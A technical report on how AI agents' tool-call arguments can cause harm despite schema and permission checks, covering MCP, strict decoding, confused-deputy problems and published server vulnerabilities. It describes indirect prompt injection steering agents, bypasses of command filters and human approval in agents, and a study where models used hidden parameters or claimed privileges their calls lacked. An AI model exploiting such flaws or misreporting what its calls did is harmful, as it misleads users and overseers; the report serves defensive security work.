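# Residual risk in the arguments AI agents pass to permitted tools

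## How a tool call is built and where it can be checked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, which are functions that do things like search a database, send an e-mail, edit a file or move money. The model only produces text, so to use a tool it writes a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with particular values, called arguments. Ordinary software around the model then runs the function.

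Many developers put the limits in that ordinary software. They give the model a small set of functions, fix the type of each argument, list the permitted recipients or file paths, and restrict what the account behind the tool may do. In *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, Saboo and Dong (2026) give the usual reason for keeping hard limits outside the model: an instruction in the prompt is a soft constraint, which an attacker can get around and which may work differently after a model update. But the model still fills in the values, so a call can pass every check and still do harm. Residual risk is the harm that remains possible through such calls.

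Saboo and Dong of Google built a demonstration agent that handles returns for a shop. In their example, an attacker with a $149 order asks for a $10,000 refund. A simpler, hypothetical version of that agent has one tool, `issue_refund(order_id, amount, note)`, which refunds `amount` dollars to whoever paid for the order and stores `note` on the order's record.

### From the description to the effect

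The developer first writes the tool's name, a plain-language description and a parameter schema, which specifies in machine-readable form what arguments the tool takes and what type and form each must have. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, says this material goes into the system message, the standing instructions in the model's input. The tool's code is not included. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the company's model, Claude, receives the schema and later the result, but never the implementation. If the description of `issue_refund` doesn't say that payments go out immediately and can't be reversed, the model can't learn this from the code.

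Suppose a customer writes that a lamp from order A-1047 arrived broken. The model's reply contains a structured block with an identifier for the call, the tool's name and the arguments: order A-1047, 149, "arrived broken". The model may have copied the order number from the customer's message, taken it from an earlier database result, or guessed it. The block looks the same in each case because it has no field for a value's source.

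The application, or a server it connects to, then checks the block against the schema, applies any other rules the developer wrote, and runs the function. The function calls the payment service with the permissions of the account it uses. The function's result goes back into the model's input as text, and the model either answers the customer or makes another call. A single task can repeat this loop many times, and the model can use each result when it writes the next arguments.

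Error messages come back by the same route and can prompt the model to retry. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* says that when a call lacks a required argument, the application returns an error, and Claude tries again two or three times with the missing argument filled in before apologising to the user. The guide also notes that a missing argument usually means the model did not have enough information. The retry can therefore produce a value that fits the schema even though the model may still lack that information.

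Much of this traffic now runs over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents. The application that hosts the model contains an MCP client, which requests the server's list of tools, passes the definitions to the model, forwards the model's calls and returns the results. The protocol's July 2026 release announcement put downloads of the main development kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of the field by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

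The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), calls tools "model-controlled", which means the model can find and invoke them on its own. It requires servers to validate all inputs and implement proper access controls, but leaves the details to them. In May, the US National Security Agency reported in its guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), that many implementations had no authentication, and that those with it often did not separate permission to read from permission to change or delete. The specification's July release tightened the rules on authorisation, but server developers still decide how closely to check `amount`.

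### Where a check can sit

The earliest check happens while the model is writing the call. OpenAI's strict mode constrains the output so that the finished call reliably fits the schema. Because this check uses only the schema, it can guarantee that `amount` is a number but doesn't affect which number the model writes.

Schema validation checks the finished call against the same schema. In calls made without strict mode, it catches the faults that strict mode prevents, such as a missing order number or the word "everything" as an amount. Schemas can express more than types, but validation can't check whether order A-1047 exists or who placed it, because the call doesn't contain those facts.

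Argument rules are conditions, written in code, that the values must meet before the tool runs. In the Agent Development Kit, Google's framework for building agents, the developer can attach such a rule as a function that runs before each call. The function receives the tool, the arguments and the agent's stored state. The example in Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents* compares a user ID in the arguments with the ID of the logged-in user. Google cautions that this approach may not work when the information a rule needs is not visible in the arguments. For the refund tool, the obvious rule is "Never refund more than the order total", but the total is not among the arguments. Saboo and Dong's demonstration has only one order, so the figure $149 can be written into the rule, but a shop's rule would have to look up the total.

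The tool's own code is a natural place to check the arguments. Google distinguishes the arguments, which the model sets, from the tool context, which the developer's code sets and the model cannot alter. With the customer's identity in the context, `issue_refund` can fetch the order, confirm that it belongs to this customer, and subtract earlier refunds from the price. Few other checks have as much access to the facts of the order. But unless the application also passes along the conversation, the function cannot tell whether the customer wants a refund or a new lamp.

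OpenAI recommends removing arguments whose values the application already knows. If the customer has picked the order from a menu, the refund tool should not ask the model for an order number, because code can supply it. This is probably the cleanest fix for any single argument, since the model no longer writes the value and so can't get it wrong. It works only where the application knows the value, and it doesn't settle whether a refund was the right action.

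The last check is on the permissions of the account the tool uses. Google describes two arrangements. The tool can act under the agent's own account, where read-only rights prevent it from writing data regardless of what the model produces. It can also act under the user's account, which limits the agent to what the user could have done alone, though users often grant broader permissions than the agent needs. The second arrangement hardly applies to refunds, because shops do not let customers issue their own refunds. The tool has to use the shop's account, and the payment service can then check only the account, the operation and the amount, because it does not receive the reason for the payment.

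A person can also approve the call. The MCP specification recommends that applications show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, and the protocol lets a tool pause midway to request confirmation. The user knows what they asked for, which no code in the chain can determine with certainty. In the shop, however, the user is the customer who would receive the money, so an employee would have to approve the call to guard against fraud.

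### Which arguments carry authority

A wrong digit in `order_id` is a very different mistake from a wrong word in `note`. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority-bearing arguments, which determine where a tool's power is directed or what it executes, from content arguments, which carry text or data to a destination that something else has fixed. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and e-mail the summary to the user's boss. The task requires the page to influence the body of the e-mail, but the page should not determine the recipient. A rule applied only to the call as a whole must either block the e-mail the user wanted or also allow one sent to a recipient the page chose.

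In the refund tool, `order_id` is authority-bearing because it selects the order and, through it, the person who gets paid. `note` is content. `amount` doesn't fit neatly into any of the six roles Fan and colleagues use to sort arguments (target, command, credential, content, selector and control), but it counts as authority-bearing because it determines how much of the shop's money moves. The label "content" applies only to the current call. If a second agent later reads the order's record, whatever `note` contains becomes part of that agent's input.

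### The confused deputy and indirect prompt injection

Programs that act for one party with another party's powers caused problems long before language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so the operators gave it a licence to write there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler's licence covered that file too, so the operating system allowed the write, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

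Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, its licence and its user, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given write. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the operators added the licence, which made it wrong even though nobody had changed it. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. The user would then have had to supply a token for the billing file, and would not have had one.

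`issue_refund` has the same problem as the compiler. The shop's account can refund any order, and an order number identifies an order without showing that the caller may refund it. The MCP specification warns that an identifier handed out by a server, such as one for a shopping cart, "is a name, not a capability", and says the server should check the caller's authority over it on every call. That check helps only if the server knows on whose behalf the agent is calling. If the server treats the agent's account as the caller, every order in the shop passes. Surapani and colleagues make the general point that an agent can hold a valid credential and still lack authority for the specific request.

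A language model makes the deputy easier to confuse. In indirect prompt injection, someone changes what an agent does by planting instructions in material it will read, such as a web page, an e-mail or a document attached to a return. The attacker needs no access to the agent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the values to the database separately, so that it never executes a value. A language model receives everything as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and expects the risk to stay. This expectation is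 based on how the models work, not on measurements, but the resulting advice to use ordinary code to limit what the system can do, and to plan for the model being fooled, is sound either way.

### Residual risk as a set

To make residual risk exact, take a *case* to be a tool call together with the situation in which the model makes it: what the user asked for, where each value came from, what the records contain. Let *A* be the set of cases that all the checks accept, and *G* the set of cases in which the call is both authorised and harmless. The residual risk lies in

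*R* = *A* ∖ *G*,

the accepted cases that are not good ones. *A* is the intersection of what the individual checks accept, so another check can only shrink it or leave it alone. It may shrink *G* ∩ *A* too, and then the agent fails at tasks it should have completed.

The definition has to include the situation, because the same call can be right in one situation and wrong in another. A refund of $149 on order A-1047 is in *G* if the customer asked for the money back, but not if the customer asked for a replacement and the model misread the message. The schema, the order total, the customer's identity and the shop's account are the same in both cases, so checks that use only these facts cannot accept the first refund and refuse the second. The developer can either block both or give a check the missing information, which here is what the customer asked for.

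This is also why fixing the tool does not empty *R*. A fix makes the code do what its developer intended, but when the customer wanted a new lamp, `issue_refund` already worked as intended and paid the stated sum on the stated order. The NSA asks developers to validate inputs against schemas, expected ranges and the intended context of use. A developer can write down schemas and ranges in advance, but the context changes with each request.

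*R* contains what can happen, but not how often it happens or how much harm it does. David C suggests planning for the worst that an attacker with direct access to the tools could do. For the refund tool, that could be a full refund on every eligible order in the shop, even with a perfect check on order totals.

Accepted calls go wrong in four ways, and each needs a different defence.

The program behind the tool may treat a value as a command, a flaw that can be fixed in the tool itself. If `issue_refund` pastes `note` into a database command, text meant for the record can become part of the command. The NSA describes open-source MCP agents in which unsanitised arguments let attackers run their own commands.

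Someone without authority may have chosen the value. For example, the order number may be real and the amount within the limit, even though both came from a line planted in a document the agent read.

The model may get the arguments wrong even without an attacker. For example, it may refund the customer's previous order by mistake, or refund the full price when the customer asked for only the delivery charge.

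A call can also cause harm when every authority-bearing value is correct. For example, a note can disclose another customer's address to anyone who opens the record. Fan and colleagues expressly exclude harmful text in a permitted field from their defence's guarantees. Harm can also build up over several calls that are each acceptable alone. Forty refunds of $149, each under a $150 limit, total $5,960. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of failure as plausible calls adding up to an unsafe workflow.

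## What a parameter schema rules out and what it lets through

Developers usually write a tool's schema in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing JSON data. Models write their tool calls in JSON, a format made up of named fields. A first draft of the schema for `issue_refund` might declare only that `order_id` is a string, `amount` is a number and `note` is a string. This rules out very little because, as JSON Schema's *object* explains, listed fields are optional by default and unlisted fields are valid. An empty call passes this schema, and so does a call with an unanticipated fourth field.

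A schema uses keywords to restrict arguments. `required` names the fields a call must contain, and setting `additionalProperties` to false bans any field the schema doesn't list. `enum` limits a field to a fixed set of values, such as "damaged" and "late" for a `reason` field. `minimum` and `maximum` limit the size of a number, `minLength` and `maxLength` limit the length of a text, and `format` requires a known form such as a date or an e-mail address. `pattern` requires a text to match a regular expression, which is a compact notation for the shape of a string.

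Patterns are easy to get wrong. Suppose the shop has moved to six-digit order numbers. The pattern `[0-9]{6}` accepts any text containing six digits in a row, including a nine-digit number or a whole paragraph, because JSON Schema doesn't anchor the expression to the start and end of the string. Mintlify's reference on string keywords marks this as important. To accept only six-digit numbers, the developer has to write `^[0-9]{6}$`.

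Some limits are stated in a field's description instead of a schema keyword. In an example from Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API*, a smart lamp's brightness runs from 0 to 100, but that range appears only in the description, and the schema accepts any integer. Google's model, Gemini, will probably respect the description, though a brightness of 500 would still be valid under the schema.

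A schema can also make one field depend on another, provided both are in the call. In one of JSON Schema's examples, an address may include a department only if its type is "business".

### Checking a finished call and constraining an unfinished one

A validator either accepts the finished call or returns an error. Model Context Protocol (2025) recommends that the application pass this error back to the model. If the schema caps a refund's `amount` at 500 and the model submits 900, it may well retry with 500. That call passes, even though nobody asked for a $500 refund.

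Constrained decoding applies the schema earlier, as the model writes the call. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from a list of candidates with probabilities. The provider compiles the schema into a grammar, and at every step its software removes the candidates that could not lead to a valid call. Once `order_id` holds six digits, for example, the model can only write the closing quotation mark. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers. Without strict mode, the model might write the word "two" instead of the number 2. Strict mode ensures that the value is a whole number, but 3 would be as valid as 2.

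OpenAI's earlier JSON mode made the model produce valid JSON but did not ensure that the JSON matched a particular schema. OpenAI launched strict schemas in 2024 to fix this, according to its *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*.

Strict mode can make a model invent a value it doesn't have. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* requires the developer to mark every field as required. A model that begins a refund call without knowing the order number then has to write six digits, because the grammar allows nothing else. In an ordinary call it might have left the field out, and a validator would have caught the omission. OpenAI warns that the model will always try to fit the schema, which can lead to invented values when the input is unrelated to the schema. The remedy is to allow `null`, an explicit empty value, and have the application ask the customer whenever a null arrives. Gemini's ANY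 mode makes the model call a function in reply to every prompt, so the model can't ask the customer for the number instead.

Developers can also easily assume that strict mode is on when it isn't. In its newer Responses interface, OpenAI tries to convert each schema to the strict form and falls back to best effort if it can't. Its older Chat Completions interface leaves strict mode off unless the developer turns it on. Developers using Anthropic's models have to turn it on for each tool, and can't use it for the company's ready-made computer and browser tools. Google promises adherence to the schema in its VALIDATED and ANY modes, but applications that supply only their own functions default to a third mode, AUTO.

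The providers don't enforce the same keywords either. OpenAI's decoder enforces numeric bounds and patterns, except for models that a customer has fine-tuned. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists numeric bounds and string lengths as unsupported, and the company's interface rejects a schema that contains them. Helpers in Anthropic's development kits avoid the rejection by moving a `maximum` of 500 from the schema to the field's description. Some helpers then check the result against the original schema. Without that check, the $500 limit is only a sentence in the prompt, the kind of soft constraint Saboo and Dong warn about.

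Developers have good reason to validate calls to strict tools, even though Anthropic's page on the feature says they don't need to validate and retry. According to the same page, a refusal or a reply cut off at the length limit may not match the schema, and the decoder doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of `enum` values. A program that uses case-sensitive comparison for those values can therefore fail on a call that the provider counts as valid.

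### Fields the schema does not list

The ban on unlisted fields matters most when a server accepts fields that its documentation doesn't mention. *HALLPERM* (Alam, Ahad et al., 2026) measured how often models try such fields. Each of its six tools had a documented schema, which the model saw, and an actual schema with further parameters that the server would silently accept. The messaging tool, for example, documented a recipient and a body but also took a hidden `bcc`, and the file tool took `delete` and `sudo`, which runs an operation with administrator rights. Three other tools queried a database, ran code and looked up users. A weather tool with no risky hidden parameter served as the control.

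The tasks, such as sending someone a copy of a chat without the other person knowing, required the hidden capability. Each came in four phrasings, from a bare instruction to an urgent plea. Alam and colleagues ran all of them under two system prompts. In the baseline prompt, they urged the model to try its best with the tool even if the documented parameters didn't cover the task. In the hardened prompt, they forbade unlisted parameters and instructed the model to tell the user when it could not do the task.

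They tested sixteen models, for a total of 768 runs (16 × 6 × 4 × 2). Eight were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. The other eight were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.6, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash.

The first metric is the share of runs in which the call contained a risky hidden parameter, which was 0.78%, or six calls. Three came from Qwen2.5-7B, two from Llama-3.1-8B, one from Qwen2.5-14B and none from the proprietary models. The 128 weather runs had no risky parameter to find, and the rate among the other 640 is 0.94%. Alam and colleagues report that the hardened prompt cut the overall rate from 0.93% to 0.60%, but with six calls in total, that is a difference of one or two calls, too few to attribute to the prompt.

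A validator that enforced the documented schema and banned extra fields would have rejected all six calls. The ban is worth including despite the models' good record, because it takes only one line and the study included no attacker.

The second metric is the share of runs in which the model's text alongside the call claims a privilege that matches one of the hidden parameters, as judged by a keyword filter and then another language model. This share was 65.95% overall and between 58% and 75% for every model, and the hardened prompt did not lower it. In one example, a user asks the agent to run code outside its sandbox, the closed environment that keeps the code away from the rest of the machine. The agent writes that the code will run outside the sandbox, but its call contains only the documented `code` field, and the server would run the code inside the sandbox.

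Alam and colleagues call this a safety illusion and conclude that checking arguments misses the main risk, but their data support a narrower conclusion. In that example the privileged action never happens, and the harm is that the user believes it did. The tasks asked for the privilege, the baseline prompt pushed the models to attempt it, and there was no live server on which anything could go wrong. For the code tool the share was 100% across all sixteen models, although half of those runs told the model to inform the user if it couldn't do the task, so the judge may also have counted some refusals that named the missing privilege. The metric does add evidence that an agent's account of a call is a poor guide to what the call did, which matters wherever a person approves actions based on that account.

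The code tool has a larger gap that neither metric measures. Its one documented field, `code`, accepts any program, and only the sandbox limits what that program can do. A model can therefore try to delete a file without using a hidden parameter.

### From a million order numbers to one

With the anchored pattern, `order_id` can take 1,000,000 values. Suppose 40,000 of them match real orders, and 2 of those orders belong to the customer in the conversation.

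| Check | Order numbers left | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Six-digit pattern | 1,000,000 | The call |
| The order exists | 40,000 | The shop's database |
| The order is this customer's | 2 | The database and the customer's verified identity |
| The customer means this order | 1 | The conversation |

The schema is only a first check. It rejects malformed strings, most of which would have caused an error later anyway, but it still allows all 39,998 orders that belong to other people.

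The existence check would stop 96% of random guesses, but a wrong order number is often not a random guess. The model may have copied it from a forwarded e-mail or an earlier search result, in which case it probably belongs to a real order and the ownership check has to stop it. That check needs an identity the model did not supply, because the model could also get a `customer_id` argument wrong.

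If the schema also requires the amount to be in whole cents up to $500, it allows 50,000 amounts and therefore 50 billion pairs of order and amount. Suppose the customer has two orders, which cost $149 and $60. Code that checks that the customer owns the order and that the amount doesn't exceed its total leaves 14,900 + 6,000 = 20,900 pairs, only one of which is what the customer wants.

An `enum` of valid orders could rule out more than a pattern. OpenAI allows at most 1,000 `enum` values in a schema, so the shop's 40,000 orders won't fit, but this customer's two would. The application would still have to look them up first, then build a schema for that conversation. Anthropic has to compile a new grammar for each new schema, which slows the first request, and it keeps the schema for up to 24 hours without the protections it gives to messages. The company tells developers not to put health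 information in `enum` values, and a pharmacy's order numbers could count as health information if they identify a patient.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends several layers of checks in *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs*. The first is strict decoding, which removes much of the validation work, though AWS says it doesn't replace validation by the application. Validation code then checks types, ranges, lengths and patterns before the tool's own logic runs. AWS also relies on this layer for what strict decoding can't cover, including relations between fields, facts held elsewhere and values the model can't know. For refunds, this layer has to include the database lookup. Next, a gateway in front of the tools applies business rules, such as a ceiling on payments, which staff can change without redeploying the tool. AWS offers a separate logic checker for conditions that neither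 a schema nor a simple comparison can express.

AWS says a common mistake is to validate what users type but trust the values an agent produces. It also recommends that errors give only the category of failure, since internal details help someone who is probing the system. The refund tool should therefore return the same error for an order that doesn't exist and an order that belongs to someone else. Otherwise a customer could use the agent to find out which of the million order numbers are real. AWS also recommends an alarm on the rate of failed validations, which is useful against clumsy attacks. The alarm would miss a refund on the wrong one of the customer's two orders, because that refund passes every validation.

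### How much to leave to the model

How many values a check must screen depends on how the developer designed the tool. In the strictest design, the application fills in the identity or the account. For example, code can supply the order number that a customer picked from a menu. OpenAI's version of the refund tool, `submit_refund()`, then takes no arguments, so the model can't specify another customer's order.

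This design requires the application to keep track of what the customer is talking about. If a customer picks the lamp from the menu and then starts complaining about a chair, a refund for the chair would go to the lamp's order. The design also doesn't suit an employee who handles returns by telephone, because that employee works on many customers' orders. The shop needs a second tool for this, with a customer field and a rule about which customers the employee may serve.

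A looser design gives the model several narrow tools with typed fields. The shop could replace `issue_refund` with one tool that refunds an item, one that refunds the delivery charge and one that sends a replacement. Code would calculate each refund, so the `amount` field would no longer be needed. OpenAI advises designing such tools so that invalid states are impossible to express. Its example of a bad design is a light switch with separate `on` and `off` fields, because a model could set both to true.

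Narrow tools take more work to maintain. If an employee wants to offer $20 for a scratched table, somebody has to write a new tool first. Each definition takes up room in the model's input, which the developer pays for, and a long list makes it harder for the model to choose correctly. OpenAI suggests fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn and Google at most 10 to 20, while Anthropic caps strict tools at 20 per request. OpenAI lets newer models search for further tools when they need them, which eases the limit but adds another choice the model can get wrong. Schemas and code also stop matching as people edit them, so OpenAI recommends generating one from the other or having an automated check flag changes to either. Narrow tools also move some of the risk from the arguments to the choice of tool. If a customer wants a new lamp and the model picks the refund tool, the customer gets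 money instead, even though every field in the call is correct.

The opposite design is a single tool that takes a free-form command or query. OpenAI supports this with custom tools, which accept any text, and its example is a tool that runs Python code the model writes. Such a tool can answer questions that nobody foresaw, and its definition rarely needs to change. But the schema can check almost nothing, because the recipient, the amount and the operation are all inside one string.

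Developers can narrow that string with a grammar of their own, which could limit database queries to a few permitted forms. As with a schema, though, a well-formed query can still fetch another customer's row. Grammars are also hard to write. OpenAI's interface may reject one that is too complex, and the company warns that a poorly fitting grammar can lead the model to produce output that is valid in form but wrong in meaning.

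A free string parameter is hard to justify in a tool that moves money. It makes more sense for an analyst's agent that queries a copy of the sales data through a read-only account, because a bad query can't change a record. The account still has to exclude any data the analyst shouldn't see, because a schema that accepts any string won't block queries for it.

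## Argument values that the program behind the tool reads as commands

A string field such as `note` passes the schema check if it holds text of a permitted length. The tool then usually sends that text to another program, such as a database, a command-line utility or a web client, in which some characters have a special meaning. Part of a value that passed the check can therefore act as an instruction.

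Ordinary data can trigger the problem. Suppose `issue_refund` builds a database command by pasting the note between two apostrophes, and the model writes "Lamp left with Mrs O'Brien, arrived broken". The database treats the apostrophe in the name as the end of the note and parses the rest as part of the command. In this case the command just fails and the note is lost, but an attacker who chose the rest of the text carefully could change what the command does with a note that still satisfies the schema.

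*MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) observes that MCP servers typically pass the values a model generates straight to the underlying tool, and that some skip validation or paste the raw text into functions that execute it. Developers can easily make the mistake AWS warns about and assume those values come from inside the system, when the model may have copied them from a web page.

### Five classes of flaw

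The non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of numbered classes of software weakness. Five of these classes matter most for tool calls.

| Class | What reads the value | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Argument injection (CWE-88) | A command-line program | The program takes the value as an option that changes how it runs |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | The shell, which interprets typed commands and starts other programs | The shell runs part of the value as a command of its own |
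| SQL injection (CWE-89) | A database | The database executes part of the value |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | The file system | The path leads out of the folder the developer had in mind |
| Server-side request forgery (CWE-918) | A web client | The client fetches an address the developer meant to keep out of reach, often inside a private network |

Developers who have dealt with command injection can still miss argument injection. A value can start a second command only if it contains characters that the shell treats as separators, and a developer can block those characters or avoid the shell. But a value can be read as an option without any separator, because command-line programs usually recognise options by the hyphen at the start. MITRE's *CWE-88* gives the example of code that passes a file name to a file-listing program after checking that the name contains only letters, digits, underscores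 and hyphens. The check stops extra commands and paths to other folders, but it accepts a name that begins with a hyphen, which the program then reads as an option. MITRE notes that blocking separate commands can make developers more confident that the program will process only the options they wrote.

MITRE's *CWE-78* also covers programs that accept a whole command from outside. Agents are often designed to work this way, as with the free-form command tools described earlier. The developer then has no unintended interpretation to fix, and only the permissions or the environment in which the command runs can limit what it does.

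Path traversal and request forgery use a path or web address whose destination depends on how the file system or web client resolves it. Neither strictly involves a command. Path traversal is an old and common problem. GCVE's *CWE-22*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists 16,019 vulnerabilities that refer to the class. Request forgery matters because a server often sits behind a firewall and can reach internal pages that an outsider can't. MITRE's *CWE-918* marks the weakness as often prevalent in AI products and lists a language-model toolkit flaw that attackers used in April 2026 to probe for open network ports.

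In the refund tool, the anchored six-digit pattern protects `order_id` against all five classes, since digits alone can't form an option, a separator or a path to another folder. No such pattern would work for `note`, because customers use punctuation. The exposed arguments therefore tend to be the ones a schema can't restrict tightly, such as search terms, file names, web addresses and free text. A flaw in the tool can also turn a content argument into an authority-bearing one, because a note that the database executes does more than add text to the order's record.

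### A Git reference that Git could read as an option

Git is a program that keeps the history of a software project, and a Git reference, such as a branch name, identifies one version in that history. Anthropic's official MCP server for Git, mcp-server-git, offers agents the tools `git_diff`, which compares versions, and `git_checkout`, which switches between them. Until December 2025, the server passed the values for both tools directly to Git's command-line program.

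MITRE's *mcp-server-git argument injection* (2025) records the flaw as CVE-2025-68144. If an argument value looked like an option, Git treated it as one, and an attacker could use this to overwrite files. A developer who approved `git_diff` on the assumption that comparing versions only reads files would have been wrong. The call could still satisfy the schema, because an option and a branch name are both strings.

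An attacker could get an agent to supply the harmful value by planting an instruction where the agent will read it. Cyata, the security firm that reported this flaw and two others in the same server, told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic MCP Server Flaws Lead to Code Execution, Data Exposure*) that servers act on a model's decisions, which prompt injection can manipulate. OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Git MCP Server Enable Code Execution* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database, covers all three flaws and lists them as fixed. One of the other two, CVE-2025-68145, concerns the server's restriction to a single repository and falls under path allowlists.

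After Anthropic's fix, the server refuses any value that starts with a hyphen and confirms that the value resolves to a valid reference before running the command. The refusal hardly restricts users, because Git doesn't normally let them create a branch whose name begins with a hyphen. The second check is stricter, because the developer no longer has to foresee every harmful form a value might take. Like the check that an order number exists in the shop's database, it still accepts a valid value that isn't the one the user wanted. If the user wanted the branch `release-2` and the model writes `release`, which also exists, the server switches to the wrong version.

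Sources disagree about how serious the flaw was. MITRE lists a score of 6.3 out of 10, or medium, on version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), with a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality. GitLab's advisory database gives it 7.1, or high, on version 3.1. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) calls it critical. CVSS reserves that label for scores of 9.0 and above, but the scores in the paper's reference list are 8.1 and 6.4. The paper also describes a value that makes a shell run commands, whereas the public record describes an option that makes Git overwrite files.

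The lower ratings fit the record better, although overwriting a file can lead to code execution if another program later runs that file. The press reports of code execution covered the three flaws together, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 18 December 2025. The description affects the repair as well as the score, because a developer who believed that the shell was the problem might remove it and leave the option flaw in place.

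Users also have to check which release they run. The record gives 2025.12.17 as the fixed version, but GitLab lists all versions before 2025.12.18 as affected, so 2025.12.18 is the safer minimum.

### Checks that read a value differently from the program

mcp-server-git lacked the check. Developers can also add a check that interprets the value differently from the program behind the tool.

Markdownify is an MCP server that turns web pages and files into Markdown, a simple text format. Its web-page tool takes a URL and originally checked little beyond whether the field was empty. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-5276* (2025), an attacker could write a prompt that made the server send requests to addresses the attacker chose and return the responses, which might contain sensitive information. The maintainers' first patch accepted only ordinary web addresses and refused those on private networks.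 Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* that a user soon commented that the validation was minimal and had inherited the gaps of the project it came from.

The user was right. *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package* (2025), published by the security company Snyk in December 2025, describes a way around the patch as a separate flaw. The test for private addresses did not handle host names properly, and the web client followed redirects without checking where they led. A URL normally contains a name, which the client turns into a numeric address only when it connects, and the site at that address can then redirect the client. The patch checked the text of the first URL, although the harm depends on the last address the client contacts.

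This check works better at the connection itself, where code or a firewall can test every address, including those reached through redirects. Snyk's entry lists no fixed version for the bypass. GCVE's record of the original flaw, which the assigning organisation updated in August 2026, lists only versions before 1.0.0 as affected. That doesn't show whether version 1.0.0 also fixes the bypass.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a similar mismatch in its check for shell commands that only read data. MITRE's *Claude Code Command Validation Bypass Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025), numbered CVE-2025-66032, attributes the flaw to errors in parsing those commands, which let a command pass as read-only and then run arbitrary code. To exploit this reliably, an attacker had to get untrusted content into the model's input, which is the usual condition for indirect prompt injection. Anthropic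 fixed the flaw in version 1.0.93. Its severity again depends on the scale. It scores 8.7 (high) on CVSS 4.0, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also lists a score of 9.8 (critical) on version 3.x.

Shell commands are especially hard to check because the shell rewrites them before running them. It fills in variables, removes quotation marks and splits the text into words. A check that skips one of these steps, or gets one slightly wrong, examines a different command from the one that runs.

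Other agents have had flaws similar to Claude Code's. The security firm Trail of Bits reports in *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* that it bypassed human approval in three popular agents by injecting arguments into commands the agents could run without asking. According to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026), a survey by the company Adversa AI found that attackers could bypass the command filters in 10 of 11 open-source agents because the filters and the shell interpreted commands differently.

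### Two counts of published flaws

Shi et al. and He et al. each counted the publicly reported vulnerabilities in MCP software. Both searches ran to February 2026, but the counts differ widely.

Shi and colleagues looked only at open-source servers. They searched the US National Vulnerability Database for "MCP" and kept 35 of the 116 results. They also took 100 popular server projects on GitHub and read 147 issues that mentioned security or vulnerabilities. In those issues they found 18 more flaws that had no record in the database.

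He and colleagues searched only CVE records and found 119. After removing duplicates and invalid entries they had 108, of which 72 used "MCP" to mean something else, such as a component in a Linux driver. They dropped another 8 that mentioned the protocol only in passing and 4 that were incomplete or unconfirmed. Their count includes records about clients, which connect an application to servers, and software development kits (SDKs), which programmers use to build both.

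| | Shi and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws kept | 53 | 24 |
| Flaws in servers | 53, across 45 servers | 11 |
| Flaws in clients and SDKs | Not counted | 13 |
| Injection, remote code execution or path and address flaws | 43 (81%) | 16 (67%) |

Shi and colleagues call the family in the last row "taint-style", meaning that an untrusted value flows into a sensitive operation. The family's 43 cases are 27 command injections, 9 path traversals, 3 request forgeries, 2 code injections and 2 SQL injections. The ten cases outside the family involve unauthorised access or attacks on the network connection. Argument injection is not a separate category, so the counts don't show how often it occurs.

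He and colleagues attribute 18 of their 24 flaws (75%) to poor input validation. That group is slightly wider than the family in the table because it includes a script flaw in a web page and a text pattern that an attacker could make extremely slow to process. In their appendix, they label 8 of their 11 server flaws (73%) as poor input validation, which is fairly close to the 81% of Shi and colleagues. The two studies therefore roughly agree on the mix of server flaws, though 11 is a small number.

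Their counts differ, and the extra GitHub issues explain only part of the gap. Shi and colleagues kept 35 server flaws and He and colleagues kept 11 from similar searches of databases that largely hold the same records. Much of the difference must therefore come from how each team defined an MCP vulnerability. The smaller dataset also has clear omissions. It lacks the original Markdownify flaw, although that flaw has been public since May 2025 and its description mentions MCP. It also lacks a critical flaw in Anthropic's MCP Inspector that He and colleagues discuss elsewhere in their paper.

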